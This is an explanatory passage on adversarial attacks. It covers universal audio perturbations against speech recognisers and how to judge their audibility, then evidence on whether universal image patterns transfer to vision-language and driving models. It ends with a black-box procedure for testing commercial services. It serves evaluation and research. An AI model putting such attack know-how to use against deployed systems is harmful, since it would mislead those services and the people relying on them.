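A digital recording is a list of samples, each giving the air pressure at one instant. Speech recordings often have 16,000 samples per second, stored as whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. A universal perturbation is one short waveform that the attacker adds to many recordings, and an l-infinity bound of 100 on this scale means that it may not change any sample by more than 100. To attack a speech recogniser, the attacker can choose a waveform that raises the loss on the correct transcript. The evaluator can then measure the share of words that the recogniser gets wrong.

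The bound says little about what a listener hears. Consider three perturbations that all have an l-infinity norm of 100:

- Adding 100 to every sample shifts the whole waveform by a constant, which is inaudible apart from a possible click at each end.
- Changing a single sample by 100 produces at most a faint click.
- Adding 100 to eight samples, subtracting it from the next eight, and so on produces a steady buzz at 1,000 hertz, a frequency that people hear well.

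How loud a perturbation sounds also depends on the recording it is added to, because loud sounds mask quieter ones that are close to them in pitch and time. If speech peaks at 10,000, a perturbation of 100 is 40 decibels below the peak. In a whispered passage that peaks at 500, it is only 14 decibels below, and in a silent pause nothing masks it. A universal perturbation cannot avoid these pauses, just as a universal image perturbation cannot avoid clear skies.

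A report on an audio attack should give the perturbation's loudness relative to each recording, along with ε, and include a listening test with quiet passages. The control should be random noise with the same loudness and a similar spread of frequencies, since white noise and a low hum with the same bound can affect a recogniser very differently. The evaluation should also shift the perturbation in time, because an attacker who plays it through a loudspeaker cannot line it up with the first sample of every sentence.

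### Evidence on deployed models

The vision-language results come from open models, most of them small by current standards. The four systems in the X-Transfer tests date from around 2023, and their language models have at most about 7 billion parameters. LAMP's targets are also open models, mainly from 2023 and 2024. The driving models are older, with CILR and CILRS dating from 2019 and MotionTransformer from 2022. None of these three studies tested a commercial service, so their success rates cannot be assumed to hold for current deployed models.

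The X-Transfer results are a reason for concern about any product built on a public CLIP encoder, because the attacker did not need that encoder to compute the pattern. It is harder to predict whether a pattern would work against a service with a privately trained encoder. Such a service may also resize, compress or divide images before passing them to the model, and each of these steps can weaken the pattern.

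Testing such a service requires no gradients once the pattern exists. An evaluator can submit the same images clean, with random noise of the same size, and with the universal pattern, then compare the three error rates. Because these models can give different answers to the same input, the evaluator should repeat the test several times for each image. The evaluator should also record the model version and the date, since providers change both the models and the image processing.
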